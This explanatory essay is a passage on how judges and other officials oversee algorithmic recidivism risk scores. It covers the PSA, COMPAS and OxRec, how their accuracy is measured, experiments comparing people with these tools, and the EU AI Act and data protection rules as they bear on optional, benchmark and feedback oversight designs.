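# Human oversight of algorithmic risk scores in judicial decisions: the optional, benchmark and feedback designs

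## How a risk score is made and how it reaches a judge

A risk score is a computed estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend, be arrested again or fail to appear in court, given as a probability or a category. Judges use these scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and, in some places, when sentencing. Parole boards and probation officers use them in decisions about release from prison and supervision. A person makes the final decision, and the law increasingly requires that this person be able to check the score and set it aside. This requirement is called human oversight. How much oversight helps depends on how the score was made and on what the person overseeing it knows that the score leaves out.

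*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, found that most instruments in use rely on conventional statistics. These instruments assign a weight to each of a short list of facts about the person and add up the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working example of more advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

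### From a criminal record to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most widely used pretrial tool in the United States. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports that hundreds of localities in at least 26 states use it. The PSA uses nine factors, which staff can take from records without interviewing anyone. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the developers kept the nine factors that predicted best across jurisdictions and found that interview answers added no predictive power.

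Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and he missed a court date last year. He has never received a sentence of incarceration. The points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the guide from the organisation that supports the tool, turn these facts into three results:

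- **New arrest:** 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanour and 1 for the missed court date. That makes 7 points out of a possible 13, which converts to a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6.
- **Failure to appear:** 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the recent missed date. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4.
- **New violent arrest:** 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. The violence flag needs 4 points, so he gets no flag.

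At 23, with the same record, he would have 5 points for a new arrest and a score of 4. The weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method that estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the developers seem to have rounded the resulting odds ratios to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

To turn a score of 5 into a probability, somebody has to count what happened to earlier defendants with the same score. Zottola and her colleagues did this for 4,570 cases from 2018 to 2021 in which the county had released the defendant on a personal promise to return. The share of cases without a new arrest was 86.4% at score 1, 51.2% at score 5 and 50.3% at score 6. The man in the example therefore belongs to a group in which about 49% had a new arrest on record, and a score of 6 would have meant almost the same risk. The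 true rate is probably higher, because the county's system allowed only one outcome per case, so a defendant logged as missing court could not also be logged as rearrested.

In Pennington County, jail booking staff or pretrial staff fill in the PSA. The prosecutor's office and the public defender receive the scores before the first hearing. Jail staff use the scores for people they may release directly, and a judge uses them for everyone held until the hearing. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand or merging the three results into one, and require staff to list the defendant's result on all nine factors. A judge can therefore see that a pending charge produced 3 of the 7 points. A local policy, which the same organization's *How the PSA Works* calls the Release Conditions Matrix, is a grid that matches scores to conditions of release. The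 judge looks up the condition for scores of 5 and 4, weighs it with whatever else came up at the hearing, and may order something different.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of the company equivant, formerly Northpointe. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff ask the defendant 137 questions, some of them about family and friends, and the software returns a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Critics have written of 137 inputs to the risk score, but in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant puts the number at six and says most of the remaining questions are used to assess a person's needs. The formula is secret, so outsiders can only try to reconstruct it. Judges have read COMPAS scores at sentencing. van Dijck (2022), in *Predicting Recidivism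 Risk Meets AI Act*, recounts the Wisconsin case of *Loomis*, in which a defendant objected that he could not inspect the method. The state's supreme court rejected the objection and held that the tool, properly applied, could help a judge tailor a sentence to the individual.

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec) estimates the chance that a released prisoner will reoffend violently. Researchers built it using data on Swedish convicts and later tested it on Dutch convicts. Its inputs include age, gender, length of incarceration, education, income, alcohol and drug use, mental illness and the deprivation of the person's neighbourhood. How each input contributes to the score is public. Dutch probation officers use the tool, and for some years they worked with a version that contained errors.

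### Measuring whether a score is any good

The table follows 100 imaginary people after their release.

| Category | Predicted probability | People | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Medium | 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| High | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. It is perfect here because the tool gave 50 people a 10% risk of reoffending and 5 of them reoffended.

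The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table contains 24 × 76 = 1,824 such pairs. The person who reoffended has the higher score in 1,065 of them, and the scores are tied in 514. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.72. A tool can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated. If the predictions were 5%, 15% and 25%, the AUC would be the same because the order of the people would not change, but every probability would be half of what it should be.

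To act on a probability, a court needs a threshold. If it detains only the high group, it jails 10 people who would not have reoffended (false positives) and releases 14 who will (false negatives). If it also detains the medium group, the false negatives fall to 5 and the false positives rise to 31. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice between these outcomes normative because statistics cannot settle it. Suppose a wrongful release is *k* times as bad as a wrongful detention. For a person with probability *p* of reoffending, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from detention and *kp* from release, so detention does less expected harm when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% if *k* = 1 and 25% if *k* = 3, which is low enough to send the whole medium group to jail. Calibration matters so much because the calculation assumes that *p* is accurate. If a tool overstates risk, the court will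 jail people whom, by its own values, it meant to release.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can mislead. In the table, a threshold at "high" gives 76 correct predictions, the same number as predicting that nobody will reoffend.

Real data are less complete than the table, because a court never learns what the people it detains would have done if released. This problem is called selective labels. In Pennington County, Zottola and her colleagues had to leave out 118 cases in which the defendant was detained without bail, and another 2,956 in which the court set bail but the data did not show whether the defendant paid it. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem with a simulation that used differences between lenient and strict judges. The recorded outcome is also usually an arrest or a conviction, which depends on where police look as well as on who offends.

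### The published figures

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), the standard review of pretrial tools, covered six instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. For sentencing tools, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants. Most of the studies it reviewed reported neither calibration nor the rates of false positives and false negatives, so a court would often have had no basis for setting a threshold. OxRec scored between 0.67 and 0.69 in the Dutch test on a measure comparable to the AUC, down from 0.74 in Sweden.

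The field's standards for accuracy are modest. Zottola and her colleagues call anything from 0.71 upwards "excellent", although a tool at 0.71 gets the order wrong in roughly 29 pairs out of 100. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022), a review of machine-learning models for predicting reoffending, found that simple logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods.

Later work has mostly added reasons for caution. In Pennington County, the PSA's accuracy was only fair for new arrests (an AUC between 0.55 and 0.63) and poor for missed court dates (below 0.55). Among white defendants, attendance fell as the risk score for missed court dates rose, as it should. Among Native American defendants, who made up 63% of the cases, attendance tended to rise with the score. Of those with the lowest risk score, 43.3% made all their court dates, compared with 59.7% of those with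 the highest. A judge who trusted the score would have been stricter with the Native American defendants who were more likely to attend. Earlier validations elsewhere had mostly rated the same score fair or good, so a tool's record in other places is weak evidence of how well it will work in a new one.

### What the judge adds

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a framework for comparing judge and tool. The tool's prediction, *f*(*X*), depends on recorded facts, *X*, such as age, charge and criminal history. The judge's prediction, *g*(*X*, *U*, ε), also depends on private information, *U*, and noise, ε. The private information consists of relevant facts missing from the data, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. The noise comes from fatigue, a defendant's demeanour and other cues that carry little or no information. When making the decision, the judge may also weigh aims other than risk,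 such as deterrence and retribution.

The judge and the tool can both be compared with *m*, the best estimate that anyone could form from the recorded facts and the private information together. When errors are squared, the judge's average error exceeds that of *m* by *H*, the mean squared distance between the judge's estimates and *m*. The tool's average error exceeds it by *V* + *T*, where *V* is the error added by lacking the private information and *T* is the mean squared distance between the tool's predictions and the best ones possible from the recorded facts. The judge therefore predicts better than the tool when *H* < *V* + *T*.

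The medium group in the table shows how large the margin is. The tool gives all 30 people a risk of 30%, which is correct given the recorded facts, so *T* = 0. Suppose that a fact that emerges only in the courtroom, such as whether an employer has kept the defendant's job open, divides the group into halves with true risks of 10% and 50%. Then *V* = 0.2² = 0.04, and a judge who hears that fact is more accurate than the tool as long as the judge's estimates typically miss the true risk by less than 20 percentage points. If the fact moves the risk by only 5 points either way, the margin is 5 points, and the judge's errors may exceed that on a bad morning.

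When there is no private information and the tool fits well, *V* and *T* are both zero. *H* cannot be less than zero, so a judge who departs from such a score can only add error. If the tool fits badly, a judge can improve on it even without private information, if the judge can tell where it goes wrong. The court-date score for Native American defendants in Pennington County left a great deal of room for improvement, but it is hard to see how a judge would have noticed the problem without the county's statistics.

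Judges may not make full use even of *X*. In a bail experiment reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Dhami and Ayton (2001) found that a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Dhami (2003) found the same pattern in records from two British courts. Simple rules can predict well, so these findings do not show that the judges were wrong, but they suggest that a long hearing may add less to the prediction than it seems to.

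Judges have aims other than predicting risk. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender because the crime was serious departs from the score without misjudging the risk. We therefore learn little about how well judges predict risk by counting their departures from the score, except where the law allows them to consider only risk, as some pretrial rules do.

### People against tools in the laboratory

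Experiments avoid this difficulty by asking people only for a prediction. In the best-known one, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, drawn from a set of 1,000 real defendants in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record.

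Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average. The majority answer from 20 participants per defendant was right 67% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that was not statistically significant. A formula with just two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did as well as COMPAS. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers in* (2018), the announcement from the researchers' university, reports that the crowd and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of the defendants. Since every answer was yes or no, exactly one of the two was right in each of the other 308 cases. The accuracy rates imply that the crowd was right in about 163 of them and COMPAS in about 145. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 81% of the time, but the experiment doesn't show how anyone could know that.

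The tie between people and software overstates how well people predict. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. This range matters because a defendant normally faces one judge, not a crowd of twenty. Bansak also treated the share of participants who predicted reoffending as a probability and compared it with the output of statistical models. The crowd was overconfident and clearly worse calibrated than the models.

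Dressel and Farid had also told participants after every answer whether it was right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested how much this feedback helped. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, gave feedback to only some of the participants, and used four sets of cases that varied in how common reoffending was.

| Cases | COMPAS | People told each result | People not told |
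|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| New violent arrest (11% of defendants) | 89% | 83% | 60% |

Participants began by predicting far too many arrests, although the instructions repeatedly gave them the true rate. Those who saw the results learned how rare arrests were and answered "no" more often. The figures for this group cover only the last 10 of their 50 answers, after most of the learning. Participants who didn't see the results went on overestimating. Judges are mostly in the same position, since they may never hear what happened to the people they released.

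Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the participants in 2018 probably did well because of this design. This slightly overstates the evidence. On the original cases, feedback improved accuracy by only two percentage points, because predicting reoffending too often causes few extra errors when nearly half of all defendants reoffend. The even split helped participants at least as much as the feedback did. The 89% accuracy for COMPAS is also less impressive than it looks, since a rule that predicted no violent arrests at all would have scored the same.

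Ranking people by risk is the fairer test, and the tools still did better than people on it when the descriptions were longer. Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use, for a group in which 9% returned to prison. The half that participants judged riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, barely better than chance. The half picked out by the LSI-R, an established risk questionnaire, contained 74%, and the half picked out by a statistical model contained 80%. The extra information did not improve participants' performance. Scientific American reported at the time that the 2018 researchers contested these results.

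In the framework's terms, participants in all these experiments had no private information. They had much the same facts as the tools, every fact was relevant, and nobody met the defendant. The experiments show that untrained people seldom process recorded facts better than a formula does, but they do not show what a judge can learn from a hearing. Later evidence from real courts is more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a comparison by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) in which PSA recommendations on cash bail misclassified more defendants than judges working without the tool did, and tended to be too harsh.

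If the judge and the tool are each right about some people whom the other gets wrong, it matters a good deal whether the judge forms a view before or after seeing the score. Van Dijck distinguished three arrangements. In the optional design, the decision-maker chooses whether to consult the score and how much weight to give it. In the benchmark design, the decision-maker starts from the score or its recommendation and follows or departs from it. In the feedback design, the decision-maker first records a judgment, then sees the score and may revise the judgment.

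## What European law requires of the person overseeing a score

Two bodies of European Union law are relevant to the choice between these designs. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI systems by risk and requires that people can oversee the riskier ones. Data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Both limit how far a court may let a risk score decide a case, but neither settles whether a judge should see the score before or after forming a view.

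*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules on human oversight without changing their wording.

### When the AI Act bans a score and when it permits one

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their behaviour. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

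A reoffending score is a form of profiling, so whether it is lawful depends largely on the word "solely". In its published examples, the European Commission treats several such scores as lawful, including one that police calculate for young suspects in detention, one that supports probation officers' assessments for parole, and one that uses criminal record, violence in prison or socio-economic data to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. The Commission reasons that verifiable facts already link these people to a crime, because a court has convicted them or the authorities have detained them on suspicion.

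This reasoning is a little strained, because involvement in a criminal activity most naturally means an offence already committed, whereas the score concerns a future one. But a stricter reading would conflict with Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for assessing the risk of "offending or re-offending". Legislators are unlikely to have regulated a kind of tool they had just banned. The ban mainly affects scores for people whom nobody suspects of a particular crime, such as a list of likely offenders compiled from age, address and family background.

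Point 6 of Annex III, in the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024), covers reoffending scores used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. The Act's definition of these authorities includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so it covers prisons and probation services. The European Commission also puts scores used in criminal courts under point 6. Point 8 covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The Commission's page on point 8, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, gives software for drafting judgments as an example. A score that a judge reads at sentencing could arguably fall under either point, and the duties would be the same.

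Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The Commission's examples include a program that flags missing fields in a probation officer's risk form and one that gathers old convictions into a case file. Risk scores do not qualify, because the exemption never covers profiling.

The profiling rule matters for the feedback design because it prevents providers of risk scores from using one of the exemptions. That exemption covers systems that detect departures from earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Without the profiling rule, a provider might have argued that a judge who records a judgment before seeing the score has completed the assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the exemption because providers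 decide for themselves whether they qualify, and because people may rely too much even on a system that is only meant to support them.

A system is also high-risk when a human makes the final decision. In the example of the young suspects, the system is high-risk even though the authorities weigh the score alongside other information and decide for themselves. A system is therefore still high-risk if the official who signs off the score has no real power to change the result. The official's lack of power does matter for compliance, because high-risk systems must allow effective oversight.

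The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for consultation in May. Such guidelines do not bind the courts. The Act also applies only to "AI systems", and people disagree about whether a fixed formula like OxRec's is one.

### What the overseer must be able to do

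Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text. Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows how each applies to a risk score.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | With a risk score, for example |
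|---|---|---|
| (a) | Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know how well the tool ranks people, and notice if it fails for one group |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to rely on a computed score more than its reliability warrants |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Read "high" as a 50% risk, if that is what it means, and not as a forecast that this person will reoffend |
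| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Release someone whom the tool rates as high risk |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Take a faulty tool out of use |

Article 14 does not oblige a judge to exercise these abilities, so a judge who followed the score in every case would not breach it. The Act also requires only one overseer for a score that may help to keep someone in prison. By contrast, for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although it allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

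Points (a) and (e) are poorly suited to an individual judge. A judge who sees one defendant at a time could hardly have noticed the problem with Pennington County's court-date scores. One who did notice could ignore the score in the next case but could hardly switch the scores off for the whole county.

Point (d) bears most directly on the three designs, and van Dijck thinks all three can satisfy it. The optional design plainly does. In the benchmark and feedback designs, the judge has to look at the score and so cannot decline to use the system altogether. But the wording still favours van Dijck's view, because point (d) joins its alternatives with "or", and a judge who must read the score but may then set it aside can still "disregard, override or reverse" it.

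In the benchmark design, who holds the power to depart from the score depends on what a departure requires. If the judge must give written reasons, the judge keeps that power, though using it takes more work. If a probation officer needs a supervisor's approval, the supervisor holds the power and would have to meet the description in Article 14.

Van Dijck was writing about the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Point (d) has barely changed since then, so his conclusion carries over to the final Act. Other provisions have changed more:

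- The proposal contained no ban on predicting crime from profiling alone.
- It treated every system on the high-risk list as high-risk, without the exemptions that Article 6(3) now allows.
- It would have had overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final text asks for a proper understanding of the relevant ones, which is easier to achieve with a complex model.
- It required the organisations using a system to follow the instructions, but left them to decide who should oversee it. The final Act requires them to choose competent people.

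The AI Act's reference to automation bias was already in the 2021 proposal. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why this is the only cognitive bias the Act names.

### Provider and deployer

Suppose a company sells a tool for predicting reoffending to a probation service, whose officers use it when writing court reports. The company is the provider and the probation service is the deployer. If the service commissioned its own tool and put it into use under its own name, it would be both.

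The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A feedback design could use either approach. The software might hide the score until the user enters a judgment, or the provider might instruct the probation service to have its officers write down their judgment before seeing the score.

The deployer must then follow the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out its other main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters most in a benchmark design, and an officer lacks it if a manager reverses every departure from the score, even when the rules permit departures. The third paragraph of *Article 26* leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures,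 so two probation services could use the same tool with quite different routines. Deployers must also monitor how the system works. They must tell people when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

The Omnibus weakened a separate duty that covers all staff who work with AI. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that these staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires people assigned to oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary training.

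The Act is less clear about the judge in this example. The probation service uses the tool and may assign oversight to its own officers. The duties would then fall on the people who produce the report containing the score. The judge, who reads that report and makes the decision about prison, might be neither a deployer nor an overseer, and would then have no claim under the Act to training in what the score means.

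### The dates

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready, and the Omnibus moved the date for systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027. The law firm briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (White & Case, 2026) notes that many of the standards and guidelines are still in development.

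If a system was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, a deadline the Omnibus left in place. The date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model entered the EU market, so a prison service could acquire an unchanged older tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

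The arrangement gives authorities a reason not to change old tools. Redesigning one in 2028, even to make its predictions more accurate, could mean that the full set of duties applies two years earlier.

### When the score counts as the decision

Data protection law, by contrast, already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it.

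When police, prosecutors, prisons and criminal courts handle criminal matters, they mostly come under a different law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may authorise such decisions by law, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene.

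The *SCHUFA* judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, from December 2023, makes it doubtful that a judge's signature is enough to take a case out of these provisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the result to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If the law had covered only the bank's final decision, borrowers would have had little protection against the scoring that largely determined it.

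For Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities suggested in a joint opinion that qualified human oversight could ensure compliance with Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this no longer follows after *SCHUFA*. An organisation might meet every oversight duty in the AI Act, with an overseer fully aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions.

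The benchmark design is the most legally exposed because it makes the score the starting point. Suppose a court detains 19 of the 20 people rated as high risk in the earlier table of 100, but decides the other 80 cases with little regard to the score. The overall agreement rate could be unremarkable, even though the court's decisions on the high-risk group would look much like the bank's.

It would not prove that the score decided those cases. The judge may have detained the 19 for good reasons that the score happened to reflect. Under the feedback design, the court could check the judge's first judgments. If the judge had first decided to detain 17 of the 19, the score changed at most two decisions. The benchmark design leaves no such record, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

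It is uncertain how far *SCHUFA* applies to criminal justice. The court was interpreting the GDPR, and the case concerned a contract with a lender. The wording of Article 11 is close enough for the same reasoning to apply, and the roles are similarly divided when a probation service calculates a score and a judge acts on it. But a criminal court hears the defendant, considers other evidence and gives reasons that a higher court can review, so a judge may find it easier than a bank clerk to show that the score was one consideration among several. If the reasoning does apply, the state could still use the benchmark design, but only if a law authorised it and gave the person a right to human intervention.

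The GDPR may change. White & Case report that the Commission's wider package of November 2025 includes amendments to it, which Parliament and the member states were still negotiating when the AI Omnibus took effect.

### Who should do the overseeing

Both laws rest on the assumption that a person can check and correct a score. Laux and Ruschemeier examined the only part of the AI Act that deals with the possibility that this person may be biased, the duty in Article 14(4)(b) to enable awareness of automation bias. They found that this duty falls on the provider, which is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, so it can put a warning on the screen. But the deployer controls most of the other suspected causes of automation bias, which include tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

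Their solution is to read the two articles together. If overseers need "the necessary competence", that competence should include knowing about automation bias, and the deployer should be responsible for the causes within its control. They also argue that a provider cannot comply just by issuing a notice, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not met that standard.

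Proving a breach would be hard because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong decision does not show bias, since attentive people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had been told or check time stamps for decisions made too quickly. They add that identifying a biased decision requires knowing what the unbiased one would have been, and that no standard for judging a court's ruling exists outside the legal process.

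The last point is less of an obstacle for risk scores than for most judicial decisions. No external test can show whether a sentence was just, but a risk score can be checked against whether a released person was arrested again. This check is unavailable for everyone the court detained, a problem known as selective labels, and those are the cases in which a judge may have followed a score that was too high.

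A warning about automation bias may also lead overseers to discount accurate scores, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that a provider worried about compliance has reason to encourage this. They suggest that the Act's focus on this one bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy, under which wrongly rejecting a computer's advice is a lesser fault than wrongly following it. For a defendant, the seriousness of either mistake depends on whether it makes the decision harsher or more lenient. A judge who rejects an accurate low score, for example, may jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

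Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, considers judges who review each output and decide whether to follow it. She concludes from their professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a job for them alone. She proposes another way of involving judges that she thinks would better protect judicial values and fundamental rights. *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, the outline of a doctoral project at the Dutch research consortium AlgoSoc, raises another problem. If each judge decides when to trust the tool, similar defendants may be treated differently, and the consistency that made the tool attractive is lost.

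*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, similarly argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, who may lack full control over the systems they use. It calls for dedicated oversight bodies that would combine attention to a system's design with human review.

Ben Green, an American researcher on government use of algorithms, had made a more radical case in 2022. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable by offering a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to support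 its proposed form of oversight with evidence. The agency could adopt the tool only if the public then reviewed the justification and approved it through a democratic process.

*Human oversight of AI*, a later article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, offers some evidence of the second flaw. It reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. Requiring oversight could therefore help a court introduce a poor tool without making it any safer.

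Defenders of oversight can reply that the AI Act does not rest on oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. *Better together* (Corrêa et al., 2025) treats human oversight as a means to fairness and points to a common view that human responsibility and accountability can lead to fairer outcomes. This answers part of Green's objection. A responsible human gives the defendant someone to argue with and a decision to appeal, but neither helps much if the judge cannot tell that the score is wrong.

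A second reply comes from the previous section's comparison of judge and tool. An oversight body with statistics for the whole county could have found the problem with the court-date scores in Pennington County, which a judge could not. However, it could not have known, as a judge could, that one defendant's employer had kept a job open. This is a reason to have both, and Banks and the Tilburg paper leave room for that, since they object to relying on judges alone.

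The Act does only part of what Green wants. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and must describe their oversight measures. But they write the assessment themselves and need no one's approval, and the Omnibus now lets them refer to their existing data protection assessment for parts of it. They do not have to show that their oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the cost. Before adopting a benchmark design under such a rule, a court would have to find out how its own judges behave when the score comes first.

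## The optional design: a judge free to ignore the score

Under the optional design, a judge may study a risk score, glance at it or leave it unread, and no rule sets how much weight to give it. Van Dijck gives two reasons a judge might set a score aside. Something unusual about the case or the defendant may make the score misleading, or the tool's data may come from a country or period too different to be a guide.

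The argument for this design is that the judge keeps full autonomy and can act on private information as soon as it comes up at the hearing, without first arguing against the score.

The argument against the optional design is that similar defendants may receive different decisions depending on the judge. But judges already differed in severity before they had scores, so the design is only to blame for the differences it adds. The gap between strict and lenient judges narrows if both move some way towards the score, but grows if strict judges follow only the high scores and lenient judges only the low ones.

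### The rule in *Loomis*

The best-known legal version of this design comes from Wisconsin. In 2013 a court there sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The charges followed a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The presentence report, which corrections staff write for the judge, included COMPAS scores that classed him as high risk, and the judge mentioned them when explaining the sentence.

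The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but limited how judges may use such scores. Under *State v. Loomis*, a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. The court also required any presentence report containing a COMPAS score to carry written warnings that:

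- the developer keeps the method secret;
- the scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- the developer did not design it for sentencing.

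A judge who reads these warnings learns why to be careful with the score but not how much to adjust it. The limits on use are also hard to apply, because the court allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is difficult to separate from deciding whether to imprison them.

The duty to name independent factors is easy to meet, since the offence and the criminal record nearly always supply some. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. A judge can say this honestly and still be wrong. Measuring how much a score matters requires comparing what judges decide with and without it in similar cases, as another Wisconsin court did for bail.

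### The score in a Dane County courtroom

Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the PSA in April 2017 and began a randomised trial of it a month later with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the daily routine. Judges did not have to request scores. Each morning, court employees called assessors received a list of new arrestees from the jail, searched state and national databases for their records, and calculated 15 to 30 scores. A local matrix, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), turned each score into a recommendation. The main choice was between cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to get out, and a signature bond, where a signed promise is enough.

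At the first hearing, a judicial officer called a commissioner made that choice. Each hearing took between three and seven minutes. He usually read the printout while rereading the charges and the police affidavit. Nobody required him to record his own view before he looked at the printout. He could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, and his order stood whichever he did.

The commissioner was free to give the score no weight, but he could hardly avoid seeing it. He normally mentioned it when announcing his decision, and if he was about to finish without doing so, the assessor often spoke up. The commissioner also asked prosecutors to explain requests that differed from the printout's recommendation.

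A circuit judge could review the bail later in a case, and the printouts were also available then, but few of these judges consulted them. When a score is optional and judges have to look for it themselves, many may never see it.

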